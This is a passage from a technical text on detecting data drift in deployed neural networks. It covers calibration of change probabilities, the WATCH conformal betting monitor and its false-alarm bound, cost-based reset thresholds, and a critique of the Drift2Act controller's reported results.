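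Confirming a probability of 0.999 takes far more data, about 3,000 batches per combination. At the speed of the image experiments, this would take 150 hours on six graphics processors, or less with smaller batches. Thirty separate streams of 100 batches would be better than one long stream, because a wrong decision affects the weights and hence later values of $m$.

A partial test of calibration needs only data in which nothing changes. If the no-change model is correct, the ratio of the evidence for a change to the evidence for no change averages 1 on such data, so it exceeds 100 on at most 1% of batches, as in the earlier comparison of a false model with a true one. If the ratio estimated from the bounds, $e^{L_1-L_0}$, exceeded 100 on 5 of 100 unchanged batches, either the model or the bounds would almost certainly be at fault, since this would happen by chance at most about once in 300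 such tests. The test would not detect a bias against inferring changes, which the image experiments seem to have had.

### WATCH and its bound on false alarms

A ratio that averages 1 when nothing changes works like a fair bet. A gambler who stakes everything on each batch has no expected gain, so if the gambler becomes rich, something has probably changed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to monitor deployed neural networks online, with conformal p-values in place of a model's evidence.

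WATCH keeps the network fixed and measures how badly each prediction fits its label, for instance by the absolute error $v$. It then compares the new error with errors on $n$ earlier examples:

$$p=\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i\Big[\mathbf 1\{v_i>v_{n+1}\}+u\,\mathbf 1\{v_i=v_{n+1}\}\Big].$$

The weights $w_i$ are initially all $1/(n+1)$, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with wealth $M_0 = 1$ and multiplies it by $1+\epsilon(p-0.5)$ at each step, with $\epsilon$ equal to −1, 0 or 1. Betting on small p-values pays off when errors become unusually large. In practice, WATCH spreads the wealth over several such bets. For any threshold $c$,

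$$\Pr(M_t \ge c \text{ at any time}) \le \frac1c.$$

An alarm at $c = 100$ therefore limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. A single observation can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 observations. By comparison, one large batch can bring $m$ within rounding error of 1.

Without the weights, a harmless covariate shift could also trigger an alarm. WATCH therefore runs a second betting process that looks only at the inputs. When this process detects a shift, WATCH starts training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. It uses the classifier's output to estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and weights the earlier examples in proportion. If the estimate is right and the relation of labels to inputs is unchanged, the weighted p-values are uniform again, so the first betting process stops gaining evidence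 of a change.

If both processes react, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting. If only the main process reacts, a concept shift is the more likely cause.

On CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness, the unweighted method raised an alarm even when the alteration was slight and more than half the images were clean. WATCH raised no alarm in that case or at a medium level with 40% clean images, but it did at the strongest level with 30% clean images. On three tabular data sets with concept shifts, WATCH needed 116 to 190 observations on average to raise an alarm. An earlier method that tracks a deployed model's risk directly needed 537 to 803, with the same 1% limit on false alarms.

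The limit depends on the estimated weights because the hypothesis being tested includes their accuracy, so a poor estimate can cause an alarm even if the network still works well. Prinster and colleagues also corrected the general theorem behind the method. Earlier versions omitted the condition that a new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. The covariate-shift test satisfies this condition, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

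A limit on false alarms is also different from a calibrated probability. It bounds the probability of an alarm given no change, whereas $m$ is meant to be the probability of a change given the data. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run WATCH with a 1% limit, and every harmful shift triggers an alarm. If 10 hospitals have a harmful shift, there may also be 10 false alarms, so only about half the alarms are correct. If 500 hospitals have one, at least 99% of the alarms are correct. The guarantee holds however common harmful shifts are, but someone who receives an alarm needs to know how common they are to judge how likely the alarm is to be real.

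### When to act on a change probability

A calibrated $m$ is useful because it can be combined with costs. Suppose a missed change costs 20 times as much as an unneeded reset. With the cost of an unneeded reset as the unit, doing nothing has an expected cost of $20m$ and resetting has an expected cost of $1-m$. Resetting is therefore better when

$$20m>1-m,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad m>\frac1{21}\approx0.048.$$

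Greedy search acts when $m$ exceeds one half, which is right only if the two errors cost the same.

If $m$ is always close to 0 or 1, the relative harm of unneeded resets and missed changes has no influence on the decision. In the example with 10,000 parameters and underestimated noise, the log-odds of a change averaged +384 although nothing had changed. The learner would reset on such a batch unless an unneeded reset were more than $e^{384}$ times as harmful as a missed change.

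Strong tempering causes the opposite problem. With $T = 20{,}000$ and $\xi_0 = 0$, $m$ could not fall below about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, so the learner would reset on every batch if a missed change were more than three times as bad as an unneeded reset. If the old network's loss was 1 nat per image, $m$ also could not rise above about 0.70, so the learner would never reset when an unneeded reset was more than 2.3 times as bad as a missed change.

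Resetting on every batch can be a reasonable policy. After the first batch, the image stream has 33 batches with a change and 66 without one. If a missed change counts 20 times as much as an unnecessary reset, resetting on every batch gives a total loss of 66, and never resetting gives 660. A detector that finds 7 of the changes and raises no false alarms, as in the invented example for greedy search, gives 520.

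To do better than constant resets, a detector has to recognize batches without a change. The base rate of one third is far above the reset threshold of 0.048, so skipping a reset is right only with at least 2.3 nats of evidence against a change. In the linear model with $\beta = 2/3$ and old data worth one batch, an unchanged batch provides 0.0116 nats of this evidence per parameter on average, so reaching 2.3 nats takes about 200 independent parameters. If changes occur only once in 250 batches, a reset is worthwhile only with at least 2.5 nats of evidence for a change.

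The rule treats each batch as a separate decision. In a stream, a learner that does not reset now can still reset after the next batch, so the loss from a miss is often that of using outdated weights for one more batch. Waiting becomes more attractive if later batches will make it clear whether a change occurred.

### Choosing among several responses

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift2Act, which chooses among seven responses to drift in a deployed model. Each has a cost in arbitrary units: 0 for doing nothing, 0.05 for requesting a label, 0.2 for recalibrating the outputs, 0.3 for handing cases to a person, 1 for adapting the network to recent inputs, 1.5 for returning to an earlier version and 12 for retraining.

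Drift2Act maintains a probability for each of four states: no drift, covariate shift, concept shift, and drift in a subgroup of the data. It updates these probabilities from several signals, including how far the network's internal representations have moved and how uncertain its predictions are. Lamaakal and colleagues fitted the link between signals and states on 200 artificial streams per data set with known drift types. The controller scores each action by multiplying each state's probability by the action's expected benefit in that state, adding the products, and subtracting a penalty for that action.

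These probabilities can also be overconfident. Each signal comes from a sliding window of recent inputs, so successive signals depend on nearly the same data, but the update treats them as separate evidence. If each of 100 overlapping windows favored covariate shift by a factor of 1.1, the combined factor would be almost 14,000, before accounting for the changes of state that the model allows between windows.

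The most expensive actions do not depend on these probabilities. Drift2Act requests labels for $n$ randomly chosen examples from a recent window and computes an upper bound on the error rate in that window:

$$U_t=\hat R_t+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{\pi^2n^2}{6\delta_t}},\qquad \delta_t=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2t^2}.$$

$\hat R_t$ is the error rate in the sample. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 95%, even if the controller adjusts how many labels it requests as it goes. If $U_t$ exceeds 0.20, the controller hands cases to a person. It also schedules a return to the earlier version, or retraining if it has made such a return too recently.

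This protection can require many labels. At step 1,000, the formula requires about 370 labels with no errors to bring the bound below 0.20, and about 1,630 if the sample's error rate is 10%. In the experiments, labels arrive 50 steps late, so the window ends 50 steps in the past and the bound does not cover any change since then.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17), pictures in different styles (DomainNet) and CIFAR images with artificial drift. The table gives the number of steps on which the error rate exceeded 0.20, followed by the total cost.

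| Method | Camelyon17 | DomainNet | CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms without action | 46 / 3.2 | 63 / 4.1 | 52 / 2.6 |
| Adapting at every step | 3 / 58.0 | 6 / 64.0 | 4 / 52.0 |
| Controller without the error bound | 7 / 18.7 | 11 / 22.5 | 8 / 16.8 |
| Full controller | 0 / 24.6 | 1 / 29.8 | 0 / 21.2 |

The published figures do not fit the paper's definitions. On Camelyon17, the full controller has a recovery time of 62 steps, measured from the start of the drift until the error rate is back below 0.20. That implies at least 62 steps above the limit, but the table lists none. For the method that adapts at every step, a total cost of 58.0 at 1 unit per step implies a stream of 58 steps, but its recovery time is listed as 74.

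If the comparison between methods is still roughly right, the labeled samples matter more for safety than the drift probabilities. Both versions of the controller use the same probabilities, and adding the error bound removed nearly all the remaining violations. The main results cover only how good the actions were, although the drift times are known and the probabilities could be scored against them.
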